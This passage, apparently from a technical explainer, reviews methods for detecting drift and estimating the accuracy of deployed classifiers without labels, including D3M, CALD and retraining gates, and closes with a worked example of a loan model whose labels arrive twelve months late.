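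Garg and colleagues nonetheless found their method two to four times as accurate as earlier ones on image and text benchmarks. Models' confidences are rarely correct in practice, so a method that doesn't need correct confidences has an advantage.

They also proved that no method can estimate accuracy on shifted data without some assumption about the shift. Suppose people over 70 start to apply for loans, and the old data includes nobody that age. They might all repay, or none of them might. The lender has the same old data and new application forms either way, so any method must give the same estimate. For these applicants, that estimate will be off by at least 50 percentage points in one of the two cases.

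More generally, estimating the accuracy of any classifier is as hard as finding the best one. If a method could estimate any classifier's accuracy, the lender could apply it to a rule that approves everyone over 70 and to a rule that rejects them. The difference between the two estimates would reveal whether people over 70 repay, which the lender can't learn from the data.

### Reweighting the old cases

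If P(Y|X) has not changed, the old labels are still valid and only the mix of cases is out of date. Importance weighting corrects the mix by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones:

R₁(h) = E₀[w(x) L(h(x), y)], where w(x) = p₁(x) / p₀(x)

The weight w(x) cancels the old frequency of each input and replaces it with the new one. When groups A and B go from 80/20 to 50/50, each old case from group A gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each one from group B a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimated error is

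0.8 × 0.625 × 5% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 25% = 15%

which is correct, and the lender needed no new labels.

When there are many inputs, the lender can get the weights from the kind of old-versus-new classifier that Cai and colleagues used. If the two samples are the same size, w(x) is the classifier's probability that a case is new divided by its probability that the case is old.

Importance weighting uses real outcomes, so the model's own probabilities don't have to be right. However, every new kind of case must also occur in the old data, preferably often. A common measure of the information left after weighting is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². For the 1,000 old cases in the example, it is 640. If group B had made up only 2% of the old cases, it would be 78 after a move to 50%, and the estimate would depend mostly on 20 people.

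Reweighting cannot account for a kind of case that is missing from the old data. In the earlier example, applicants over 70 raised the total error to 15.2%, but the mix of groups A and B stayed the same. All the old cases would therefore get equal weights, and the estimate would stay at 9%.

### Uncertainty as a warning sign

Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, tested an indicator that rises on unfamiliar inputs. One draws many random samples, with replacement, from the training data and fits a copy of the model to each. For a new case x, the uncertainty is the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of the copies' predictions:

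uncertainty(x) = q₀.₉₇₅ − q₀.₀₂₅

If the copies' predictions for the same house range from 195,000 to 205,000, the training data largely determined the price, whereas a range of 150,000 to 260,000 indicates that it did not. The method assumes that the model's error is larger on inputs where its copies disagree more.

Mougan Navarro used eight public datasets for predicting numbers, such as the strength of concrete or the toxicity of chemicals to fish. He sorted the cases by each numerical input in turn and divided them into three equal parts. He trained a model on the middle part and tested it on all three, so that the outer parts acted as a covariate shift. This method kept each case's real label, unlike an artificial change to the inputs.

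He then compared each indicator with the model's mean squared error in moving windows of 50 cases. Because he first put both on a standard scale, the comparison shows whether they rise and fall together, not whether the indicator gives the right error. The scores are average differences, so lower is better:

| Model | Population stability index | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on inputs | Bootstrap uncertainty |
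|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Poisson regression | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Decision tree | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Random forest | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Neural network | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Uncertainty had the lowest score for five of the six models, but several of its leads were small compared with the variation between datasets. The thesis describes it as on par with the best method for random forests, although the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was clearly better for that model. Refitting a forest may change its predictions little, even on unfamiliar inputs, because it already averages many trees fitted to random samples.

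The scores are also fairly high in absolute terms. If the model's errors were roughly normally distributed, an indicator that stayed constant at its average would score about 0.8. For the linear models, uncertainty was therefore only slightly better than no indicator.

It was more useful for finding which inputs mattered. Mougan Navarro shifted three inputs to a model of house prices by five standard deviations each. Two were related to the price and the third was random noise. The usual tests flagged all three. He then trained a second model to predict the uncertainty, and explanations of that model's predictions correctly identified only the two relevant inputs.

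Uncertainty of this kind measures what the model has not learned, so it can miss cases that are familiar but hard to predict. If the lender has plenty of data on group B, all the copies will make much the same predictions for it, even though they are wrong 25% of the time. If group B's share grew, the error would rise but the uncertainty would not, whereas well-calibrated confidences would fall. The thesis covers only gradual covariate shift in small and medium-sized tabular datasets, and Mougan Navarro accepts that detecting degradation without labels may be impossible when nothing is known about the shift.

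### D3M: train, calibrate, deploy

Disagreement methods also look for inputs for which the training data does not determine the answer, but they do so by comparing the deployed model's predictions with alternative predictions. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M).

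In the training stage, the team gives a neural network a last layer that computes a mean and a variance for each class's score, whereas an ordinary network computes only a single score per class. The network can therefore produce many plausible sets of scores for the same case, and it converts each set into probabilities. The deployed model's prediction ȳ is the class with the highest average probability across these sets.

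The calibration stage measures how much disagreement is normal. The team draws a batch of m cases from held-out data of the training period, without using their labels. For each case it draws 5,000 sets of scores, and from each set it draws one class label at random according to the resulting probabilities. A setting called the temperature can make these probabilities more even. The disagreement rate of draw k is the share of cases where the drawn label ŷ differs from the deployed model's prediction:

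DisRate(k) = (1/m) Σᵢ 1{ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ}

The team records the largest of the 5,000 rates:

φ = max over k of DisRate(k)

It repeats this for 1,000 batches to get a reference set Φ of maximum disagreement rates.

In the deployment stage, D3M calculates the same maximum for a batch of m new cases and raises an alarm if

φ_new ≥ the (1 − α) quantile of Φ

For example, if α is 5% and 95% of the reference values are below 44%, a new batch with a maximum disagreement rate of 58% triggers an alarm. The monitor doesn't need labels or access to the original training data.

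D3M is closely related to average confidence. It draws the label for each case separately, so at a temperature of 1 a label differs from the prediction with a probability of one minus the model's confidence. For 100 cases split equally among confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the drawn labels differ from the predictions in 25% of cases on average, and the highest rate in 5,000 rounds of draws is about 40%. If the confidences fall to 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, the average rises to 40% and the maximum to about 58%. The team used a temperature of 1 in all but one of its main experiments. In the experiments that used it, D3M was in effect a test for a drop in confidence, with a reference level that allows for chance.

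### What D3M's guarantees assume

The theory in the paper's appendix covers an ideal version of D3M that searches all models of a given class. It assumes that the inputs completely determine a yes-or-no outcome and that the same rule gives the right answers before and after the shift, which excludes concept drift.

The appendix defines a shift as harmful if some model h is about as accurate as the deployed model f on the old data but disagrees with f more often on the new inputs than on the old ones. If f has become less accurate, the true rule is such a model, provided that the model class includes it.

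The reverse is not true. In an earlier example, the rules "yes if x is at least 2" and "yes only if x equals 2" were both perfect before cases with x = 3 arrived. They disagree about those cases, and only the first rule is still perfect. If the lender deployed that rule, the definition would still count the shift as harmful.

To rule out such cases, the paper requires disagreement between f and h to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's original error and κ is a limit on how much the probability of any event can differ between the old and new inputs. But disagreement between f and h is itself such an event, so its probability can't rise by more than κ, and no real shift can meet the condition. Rising disagreement can therefore warn of a possible loss of accuracy, but the theory doesn't show that one has occurred.

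The guarantee against false alarms has the same weakness, because it covers shifts that don't increase disagreement rather than all shifts that leave accuracy unchanged. The guarantee of detection also requires a good model to start with, because the number of cases it needs grows without limit as the rise in disagreement falls towards twice the model's original error. For a model with an error of 9%, disagreement would have to rise by clearly more than 18 percentage points.

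### Results on harmful and benign shifts

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. One model predicted heart disease and moved to hospitals in other places. Another recognised everyday objects and moved to a newly collected set of pictures. The third looked for cancer in images of lymph nodes and moved to a different hospital. The table gives the share of batches that triggered an alarm:

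| Cases per batch | Heart disease | Everyday objects | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

With small batches, the results varied a lot between runs, which probably explains the dip at 20 cases for heart disease. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, did better than D3M in six of the nine comparisons with up to 50 cases. But Detectron needs the original training data and needs to retrain a copy of the model during monitoring.

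These detection rates are probably optimistic. The team chose D3M's settings partly by how well those settings detected the harmful shifts, and excluded runs with more than 10% false alarms on held-out data. A hospital could check for false alarms in advance, but it would not have examples of a future shift to help it choose settings.

The team also used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no performance in the half-years from 2018 to 2021, and D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the comparison methods. To create a harmful shift, the team trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups that included more and more people over 85. Performance fell clearly, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change.

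The contrast is encouraging, but the harmful shift was also the larger one. The population changed only modestly from year to year, whereas replacing young adults with people over 85 changed it drastically. The death rate was 0.82% in the young group and 7.82% in the old one. A monitor that responded only to large changes in the inputs, whether or not they did harm, could have passed both tests. Separating the two explanations would require tests on large shifts that do no harm.

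### Fourteen shifts, sorted by harm

Nguyen and colleagues' 2026 study of tabular foundation models, which used TabPFN and TabICL, includes some shifts of this kind. These models are pretrained on millions of artificial datasets. Given a table of labelled cases and new unlabelled ones, they predict the missing labels without further training.

Before comparing monitors, the researchers measured how each of 14 shifts changed accuracy. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, a margin they derived from the number of test cases. Seven shifts were harmful, with losses from 7.4 to 83.5 points. The other seven were benign, ranging from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 9.4. A lender that tolerates a loss of only 3 points would have counted at least the 4.5-point loss as harmful.

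The study's own monitor, CALD, measures how easily further training can change the model's predictions on new cases. It takes a small "anchor" set of labelled old cases and a batch of unlabelled new ones, then adjusts the last part of the model for 50 steps, both to predict the anchor labels correctly and to move away from the model's original predictions on the new batch.

If the new cases resemble the old ones, these aims conflict and the loss on the anchor set stays high. If the new cases are different, the model can change its mind about them without affecting the anchor set, and the loss there falls. One step of size η changes the anchor loss by about

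−η‖g_a‖² − η⟨g_a, g_e⟩

where g_a and g_e are the gradients for the two aims. On familiar data the second product tends to be strongly negative, so it cancels some of the improvement. CALD raises an alarm when the final anchor loss is below the 5% quantile of the losses from calibration batches of old data.

Averaging the paper's results over the seven datasets of each kind gives:

| Monitor | Alarm on harmful shifts | No alarm on benign shifts |
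|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | 95% | 45% |
| Distance to the nearest old cases | 86% | 14% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, a general test for changed inputs | 94% | 17% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance, another distance measure | 65% | 61% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |

CALD with TabICL has the best combination of results in this table, but plain confidence comes close. Confidence does worse on benign shifts mostly because of a dataset on adult incomes. Accuracy rose by 9.4 points on that dataset, yet confidence raised an alarm every time, while CALD never did.

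CALD's result on that dataset is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which reports an AUC of 1.000 for telling shifted batches from unshifted ones. With an AUC that high, CALD should have raised an alarm on nearly every shifted batch, unless the AUC ignores the direction of the change. If the result is a mistake, CALD with TabICL would have avoided false alarms on only 43% of benign batches, slightly fewer than plain confidence.

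The researchers acknowledge that CALD raises false alarms and explain why these are hard to avoid. Accuracy depends only on how many cases fall where the model makes mistakes, but CALD responds to movement anywhere among the inputs. In an artificial example, they moved the inputs along the boundary between two classes, which did not reduce accuracy. CALD raised no alarm after a small move but did after larger ones. Its guaranteed limit on false alarms, about 7% with 50 calibration batches, applies only when the inputs have not changed.

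CALD is also slow for a monitor. The full 50 steps took 2.8 seconds per batch of 128 cases with TabICL and 8.4 seconds with TabPFN on a high-end graphics processor, though 10 steps were enough for most datasets. The researchers exclude concept drift and pure label shift from CALD's scope.

### Where disagreement fails in streaming trees

Disagreement can be informative only if the models can change their predictions. Neves, Lourenço and colleagues tested this with decision trees that grow as data arrive, in *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (ICLR workshop, 2026).

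Their method splits each new batch into two consecutive windows and makes two copies of an ensemble of 100 models. It trains each copy on a different window, using the ensemble's own yes-or-no predictions, flipped, as labels. It then measures how often each pair of models within a copy disagrees, and signals drift if the distribution of these disagreement rates differs significantly between the two copies.

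The team compared trees with small neural networks on artificial streams of 90,000 cases with five changes each. These are averages and totals over the ten streams in their results:

| Type of change | Models | Average delay (cases) | Total false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | Neural networks | 907 | 14 |
| Abrupt | Trees | 1,962 | 85 |
| Gradual | Neural networks | 1,628 | 24 |
| Gradual | Trees | 2,837 | 47 |

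Neves and colleagues attribute the difference to the trees' rigidity. A neural network can adjust all its weights in response to flipped labels, but these trees learn mainly by adding branches, and earlier splits stay in place. A typical streaming tree adds a branch only when the best split beats the next best by more than

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of cases that have reached that point in the tree and δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ at one in ten million, the required lead is 0.20 after 200 cases, on a scale from 0 to 1, and still 0.04 after 5,000. A short window of flipped labels may therefore hardly change the tree. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it directly, for example by giving the trees much larger windows or letting them reorganise old branches.

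The method also relies partly on labels. It needs them to measure the ensemble's current error, and it trains more intensively on each case when that error is high. This may help it respond when only P(Y|X) changes.

### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ mainly in what they assume and what data they need:

| Method | Main assumption | Data needed besides new inputs | Under covariate shift | Under concept drift with unchanged inputs |
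|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Probabilities are right for every input | None, once calibrated | Estimates the error | Estimate stays the same |
| Thresholded confidence | The share of low-confidence cases keeps matching the error | Labelled validation data, once | Estimates the error, but a new mix can mislead it | Estimate stays the same |
| Importance weighting | P(Y∣X) is unchanged and new kinds of case also occur in the old data | Labelled old data | Estimates the error, less precisely after large shifts | Estimate stays the same |
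| Bootstrap uncertainty | Error grows where refitted models differ | Training data, to fit the copies | Rises on unfamiliar inputs, can miss familiar but difficult ones | No response |
| D3M | Disagreement rises when accuracy falls | Unlabelled old data, for calibration | Detects many harmful shifts and some harmless ones | Only chance alarms |
| CALD | The model can contradict itself more freely on harmful shifts | Labelled old data | Detects many harmful shifts and some harmless ones | Only chance alarms |
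| Streaming disagreement | Models adapt quickly to flipped labels | Labels for measuring the current error | Works better with neural networks than with trees | Can respond only through newer labels |

A lender with good records of past loans can sensibly start with average confidence and importance weighting, because both give an error rate that it can compare with the highest rate it will accept. The two methods fail for different reasons, so if one gives an error rate of 9% and the other 15%, the model's probabilities may be badly calibrated or few past borrowers may resemble the new applicants. The lender should investigate before trusting either figure.

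Once labels arrive, these estimates can also help measure the effect of concept drift. If the weights were accurate and the old data covered every kind of applicant, concept drift accounts for any gap between the error that importance weighting predicted and the error measured later. In the earlier example where the total error rose to 17.5%, that gap would be 2.5 percentage points.

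## What should be monitored, and when does an alarm justify retraining?

An alarm justifies retraining if a newly trained model would outperform the current one on today's cases by enough to cover the cost of replacing it. Most alarms show only that something has changed, and someone then has to find out what.

The signals worth monitoring depend mainly on when ground-truth labels arrive:

| Labels | Useful signal | Failures it would miss |
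|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Error rate | A decline in one group that an improvement elsewhere offsets; a better model becoming possible while the error stays the same |
| Prompt | Calibration | A loss of ranking ability while the probabilities stay right on average |
| Delayed | Error and calibration on the newest labelled cases | Anything that has changed since those cases |
| Delayed | Early outcomes, such as missed payments, compared at the same age | Changes that affect only later outcomes |
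| Partial | A random sample sent for labelling | Small declines, and problems in rare groups |
| Partial | Error on the cases that happen to get labels | Changes among the rest, such as rejected applicants |
| Absent | Estimated performance | Concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged |
| Absent | Input drift | The same, and it can't tell harmful shifts from benign ones |
| Any of these | Missing data and latency | Wrong values that arrive on time, and real changes in the world |

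If labels can be bought, for instance by paying an expert to review cases, the money is usually best spent on a random sample. A few hundred labels can reveal a five-point fall in accuracy, and pure concept drift cannot be detected without labels. Counting missing and late inputs takes almost no effort, and in Kopanitsa's hospital systems those counts tracked the loss of calibration far better than patient demographics did.

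### How often do input-drift tests raise false alarms?

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed. The data came from a public dataset on Americans' incomes with 14 inputs. Each day's batch was a random sample from the same data that served as the reference, so every alarm was false. In a second experiment, Singh gradually raised the recorded ages by up to 20 years over 10 days, with 200 cases a day. These are averages over five runs:

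| Detector | False-alarm days out of 30, 50 cases a day | 100 cases | 200 cases | 300 cases | Drift days with an alarm (20-year shift) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index (PSI) | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 84% |
| Old-versus-new classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 46% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 90% |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 74% |
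| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0% |

The PSI can trigger false alarms in small batches. If nothing has changed and the reference data are plentiful, a PSI with B bins and a batch of n cases averages roughly (B − 1)/n. Singh used 10 bins and an alarm threshold of 0.2, so the average is about 0.18 with 50 cases and 0.045 with 200. With 14 inputs to check, at least one will almost always exceed 0.2 in a batch of 50. Singh recommends batches of more than about 200 cases, but that figure is specific to this set-up. With 20 bins, a lender would need about twice as many cases for the same average.

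Singh also tried a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Singh writes that this substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results list the same number with and without the correction for every detector and batch size.

The supposedly uncorrected figures also look too low. The last two detectors in the table compare all the inputs at once, so each runs one test a day. At a 5% false-alarm rate, they should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. Across all ten batch sizes they averaged 0.3 and 0.2, close to the 0.2 one would expect at Singh's corrected rate of 0.7%. Perhaps both sets of results used the corrected threshold by mistake, in which case the study can't show what the correction achieves. (The corrected rate is itself odd, since 5% divided by 14 is 0.36%.)

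Correcting for multiple testing reduces false alarms when a team runs many tests each day. Fourteen independent daily tests, each at a 5% significance level, would raise at least one false alarm on 51% of days (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Dividing the 5% by 14 lowers that to about 5% of days, or 18 days a year, though the tests then miss more small shifts. A team that will tolerate only one false alarm a year needs a daily false-alarm rate of about 0.3% across all its tests.

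Real monitoring is probably harder than this simulation, because real data vary from day to day even when nothing important has changed. A correct alarm in the simulation meant only that ages had shifted. Singh did not measure whether the shift would have harmed a model.

### What happens when an alarm resets the model?

False alarms matter more if a system acts on them automatically. Vaquet and Hinder tested this on four kinds of artificial stream, with 500 streams of each kind. Each stream had 1,000 cases and one abrupt change in P(Y|X) between cases 450 and 550.

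The experiments combined three models (nearest neighbours, logistic regression and a streaming decision tree) with three drift detectors, each at six alarm thresholds. The models learned from every new case even without an alarm, and an alarm made them restart from scratch. For comparison, one version had a perfect detector and another had none.

Detection clearly helped on the stream with the most severe drift, where the labels flipped. It also helped on a second kind of stream, and on a third the result depended on the model. On the stream with the mildest drift, models whose detector correctly found the change made more errors than models with no detector, and even a perfect detector did only about as well as none.

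Vaquet and Hinder then checked how the alarms correlated with the model's error in each combination of stream, model and detector:

| What increased | Error significantly higher | Error significantly lower | No significant link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of false alarms | 26 | 2 | 8 |
| Distance between the change and the first alarm | 23 | 3 | 10 |
| Number of alarms close to the change | 12 | 2 | 15 |

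The last row covers only the 29 testable combinations. It suggests that repeated resets can do harm even when each alarm responds to a real change.

Whether to reset a model after a change depends partly on how severe the change is. Suppose 500 cases remain, and the old model's error rate is now two percentage points higher than a fully trained replacement's. Keeping the old model would cause 10 extra errors. Resetting would cause 20 if the new model needs 100 cases to learn and its error rate is 20 points too high during that time. But if the change had left the old model's error rate 40 points higher than the replacement's, keeping it would cause 200 extra errors.

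The correlations may exaggerate the harm from false alarms. Many drift detectors monitor the model's errors, so a model that was already doing badly could have set off more alarms. Short streams also leave a model little time to recover from a reset. A firm that stores its old data and keeps the old model running until a new one has proved better would avoid much of this damage.

### Is drift detection ill-posed?

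Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental than badly tuned detectors. Their argument rests partly on the window dilemma described earlier, in which the size of an apparent change depends on where the analyst divides the data. Khan and Sadaoui point out that the window's length also matters, because a large window may miss rapid drift and a small one may miss gradual drift.

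Except in artificial data, nobody knows when drift occurred, so nobody can check whether an alarm was correct. Higher accuracy in the model that uses the detector doesn't show that the alarms were correct, because detectors that raise more alarms tend to produce higher accuracy, up to a point. *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* makes a similar argument and shows that even a "non-change detector" can improve a classifier's accuracy.

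Gower-Winter and colleagues compared 22 methods on 11 real or partly real streams, including electricity prices, weather and insect sensors. An adaptive random forest, which uses drift detectors to decide when to replace individual trees, had the best median rank. An ordinary random forest with no detector, retrained at fixed intervals on all the data so far, ranked close behind. A forest trained once and never updated did much worse.

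The adaptive forest had an advantage because it could learn after every case. When the team limited it to the same update times as the ordinary forests, it was not the most accurate method on any of the 11 streams. The periodically retrained forest that kept all the old data was the most accurate on eight streams, and the one that used only recent data was the most accurate on the other three.

This is good evidence for periodic retraining where labels arrive quickly and computing is cheap. It is weaker evidence against detectors, because the team never tested one with an ordinary random forest. Detectors did better when the type of model was held constant. For streaming trees, all five detector variants had a better median rank than resetting on a fixed schedule, and for naive Bayes two of the five did. However, the schedule reset these models every 32 to 120 cases, which may be too often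 for a tree.

The question "has the concept changed?" can reasonably be called ill-posed, because the answer depends on which time windows are compared. Some other monitoring questions are well defined, such as whether the model was wrong about more than 12% of last quarter's loans. The lender has fixed both the window and the limit, so the question has a definite answer once the labels arrive.

### Fewer retrainings at a bank

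A detector could also be useful without identifying concept drift correctly, if it saved work. Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Prepared for the Unknown*, tested this on data from the Dutch bank ING, which forecasts the processor time and memory its servers will need over the next two weeks. ING retrained its forecasting models every month and worried that this would become too expensive with many more servers.

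The study used about nine months of data from eight machines, with one series for processor use and one for memory use on each. The detector summarised each series by features such as its variance and autocorrelation, then compared the latest two weeks with an eight-week reference period. It did not use the model's errors. If it had signalled drift by the end of a week, the team retrained the model on all available data.

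This cut the number of retrainings by 50–67%. Compared with monthly retraining, the forecast error was lower for seven series, the same for one and higher for eight. Most differences were small, but the error for one machine's memory use rose by 19.2%. Averaged over the 16 series, the error rose by about 0.8%. That machine also had the worst result for processor use, and without it the average error would have fallen by about 0.9%.

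The troublesome machine had short, sudden changes. After each alarm, the detector paused to collect a new reference period and missed further changes in the meantime. The first retraining also came too early to include much data from after the change. Both problems are examples of the window dilemma, since the choice of window determined which changes the detector could find and what the model could learn. The team suggests monthly retraining for series like this machine's and drift-triggered retraining for the others.

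Gaps in the data were another difficulty, because the detector needs a continuous series. The team joined the values on either side of each gap, but warns that many gaps could distort a series enough to look like drift. It recommends monitoring missing values separately.

The study gives stronger evidence for retraining less often than for using the detector. The percentages suggest that each model was retrained two or three times instead of six or seven. Retraining on a fixed schedule, once every two or three months, would have avoided about as many retrainings, but the team didn't test this. Many of the models also stayed fairly accurate without any retraining. Zanotti found that retraining less often did little harm to retail forecasts, so a simple schedule seems like a serious alternative to the detector.

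### Three gates before retraining

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, put several checks between an alarm and a new model. Their system, RAR, retrains only if the situation passes three gates:

1. A drift detector has raised an alarm.
2. At least 70% of the cases in the planned training window have labels. The window starts at the estimated time of the change and covers up to 2,700 cases.
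3. The model's recent accuracy is at least five percentage points below its accuracy before the change. The earlier period ends 200 cases before the estimated change, in case the drift began sooner than the detector thought.

If the detector raises an alarm but the second or third gate fails, RAR alerts a person and keeps the current model.

The third gate measures how much performance the old model has lost, which may be more than a new one could regain. The recession that made repayment less predictable would pass this gate even though retraining couldn't help. RAR therefore tests each new model in a gradual "canary" release. The new model handles 20% of cases until 300 of them have labels, and then all cases until another 600 have labels. RAR rolls back to the old model if the new one is clearly less accurate, does worse than always predicting the most common class, or starts receiving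 corrupted inputs.

At the end of the trial, RAR looks only at the cases that exactly one of the two models got right. If the new model was right on a of them and the old one on b, the new model replaces the old one only if

(a − b) / √(a + b) ≥ 1

With 60 against 40, the result is 2, so the new model replaces the old one. With 52 against 48, the result is only 0.4, so the old model stays in use.

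RAR also treats corrupted data differently from drift. If an input freezes, goes missing too often or moves far outside its normal range, RAR stops passing those cases to the drift detector. After a rollback due to corruption, it won't retrain until the inputs have been clean for a while or a long waiting period has ended.

### Did the gates help?

They helped only when the penalty for retraining was high. Sadeghian and colleagues tested RAR on eight real streams and five they had altered by adding drift or corruption, with labels arriving 800 cases late. They scored each policy by its number of correct predictions minus the penalties for its actions, and expressed the penalty for retraining as a number of wrong predictions.

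When a retraining cost the same as one wrong prediction, the best policy on every stream was either to retrain on a schedule or to retrain after every alarm. On four of the 13 streams, RAR beat both of these policies, and also beat never retraining, within a range of costs:

| Stream | Cost of one retraining, in wrong predictions, at which RAR beat all three |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices, with corruption and then drift | 41 to 1,013 |
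| Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover, with gradual drift added | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity prices, with abrupt drift added | 237 to 961 |

When the ratio of retraining cost to the cost of a wrong prediction was below each range, it was better to retrain more freely, and when it was above the range, it was better to do nothing. If retraining with all its checks costs a lender $200,000 and a wrong prediction costs $1,000 on average, the ratio is 200, which falls within three of the four ranges. The ratio would be much lower for a small model that is retrained automatically overnight.

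Before the added change in each of the five altered streams, RAR retrained between an eighth and a third as often as a policy that retrained after every alarm. The original data probably contained some drift too, so some of those early retrainings were necessary. On a stream of poker hands with little or no drift, RAR never retrained, while the scheduled policy retrained 379 times without improving accuracy.

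At the lowest of these costs, removing the canary, and with it all rollbacks, improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams. The canary had rejected many new models that would have been worthwhile. RAR also did badly in the situation rollbacks were meant for. On the stream where the team introduced corruption subtle enough to get past the input checks, RAR finished nearly five correct predictions per 100 cases behind retraining after every alarm.

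A simpler rule often did better. It retrains after an alarm only if

estimated loss of accuracy × expected number of cases until the next alarm ≥ cost of retraining

When each retraining counted as 1 or 10 wrong predictions, this rule beat RAR on 10 of the 13 streams. When each counted as 1,000, RAR did better than the rule on five streams and worse on seven.

The main comparisons all used one type of streaming tree. In a smaller test with naive Bayes, RAR did worse than retraining after every alarm in one case where it had done better with the tree. RAR's thresholds are therefore a poor choice to copy, but the costs it makes explicit are the right ones to estimate.

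### Matching the response to the cause

Retraining is only one possible response, and often not the first one to try:

| Likely cause | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A broken or altered data feed | Missing, late, frozen or recoded inputs | Repair the feed and rescore the affected cases |
| The outcome has become more or less common | Observed rates differ from predictions by a similar factor at every level of risk | Recalibrate |
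| The model has learned an outdated rule, or has not learned about new kinds of case | A new model beats the old one on the same recent cases | Retrain |
| A faulty new version of the model or its software | The decline began with the release, and the previous version does better on the same cases | Roll back |
| Harmless input drift | The inputs have moved, but the measured or estimated error is within tolerance | Leave the model alone and update the reference data |
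| The outcome has become harder to predict | The error has risen, but a new model does no better | Leave the model alone, look for new inputs, or rely on its predictions less |

Checking the data feed first makes sense, because a model retrained on corrupted inputs may learn the fault. When the Boston hospital changed its diagnosis codes, for example, a translation table would have worked immediately, whereas retraining would have had to wait for enough patients with the new codes.

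Recalibration can be as simple as estimating a new slope and intercept, so it needs far fewer labels than retraining. It can't improve how the model ranks cases, and it can be dangerous when people's responses to the predictions change the outcomes. A rollback helps only if the previous version still suits current data, which it may not after real concept drift.

To choose between retraining and leaving the model alone, write h for the old model, h′ for a new one, N for the number of cases until the next planned retraining and c for the cost of an error. Retraining is worthwhile if

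[R(h) − R(h′)] × N × c > cost of retraining

where both expected losses R are error rates on current data. This resembles the simple rule above, but uses the gain from a new model in place of the old model's loss.

### A loan model with a 12-month label delay

Suppose a lender grants 1,000 loans a month and, in January, deploys a model that predicts default within 12 months. It tracks missing inputs and input drift every day, and missed payments every month. It also grants loans to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally reject, so that it can notice if such applicants become better borrowers.

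In February, the share of applications with no recorded income jumps from 1% to 12%, and the PSI for income passes 0.25. The lender finds that a payroll service has changed its file format, so it repairs the import and rescores the affected applications. It couldn't have usefully retrained the model anyway, because none of the new loans has a final label yet.

In April, the PSI for age passes 0.25 after an advertising campaign at universities. The lender reweights its old labelled loans to match the new applicants, and the estimated error rises from 9% to 9.4%. The increase is within its tolerance of one percentage point, so it doesn't retrain the model. The estimate assumes that P(Y|X) hasn't changed, which the lender can confirm only from repayments.

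At the end of June, every loan from January to March is at least three months old. Of these 3,000 borrowers, 90 missed two payments in their first three months, compared with 60 of 3,000 a year earlier. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The lender sorts the borrowers by the risk the model gave them:

| Predicted risk | Loans in each year | Missed two payments, last year | Missed two payments, this year |
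|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,500 | 12 | 18 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 20 | 30 |
| High | 500 | 28 | 42 |

The mix of predicted risks is the same in both years, so a riskier mix, as the model sees it, can't explain the rise. Concept drift is the likely cause. Missed payments rose by half at every level of risk, which suggests that the model still ranks borrowers well but that its probabilities are now too low. (The numbers for low-risk borrowers are too small to be sure.)

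The lender therefore provisionally multiplies the predicted odds of default by 1.5, so a predicted risk of 5% becomes 7.3%. If the lender rejects anyone with a risk above 10%, it will now reject anyone whose original score was above 6.9%. The correction assumes that missed payments lead to default as often as they used to, so the lender has to check it against the final labels.

By the following April, the loans from January to March all have those labels. The lender confirms the correction and trains a new model on these loans and older ones. In July it tests both models on the 3,000 loans from the previous April to June. The new model would have rejected 60 loans that the corrected old model would have approved, and the two models agree on the rest. Of those 60 borrowers, 12 defaulted and 48 repaid. If a default costs $8,000 and a repaid loan earns $1,000, the new model would have gained

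12 × $8,000 − 48 × $1,000 = $48,000

over the quarter, or $192,000 a year. If retraining and validation cost $100,000, the new model would pay for itself in a little over six months.

That estimate is shaky because it depends on 60 loans. If 9 of the 60 had defaulted instead of 12, which could easily happen by chance, the gain would be $84,000 a year and would not cover the cost within a year. The lender could reasonably wait for another quarter's labels, at a likely cost of about $48,000 if the original estimate is right.

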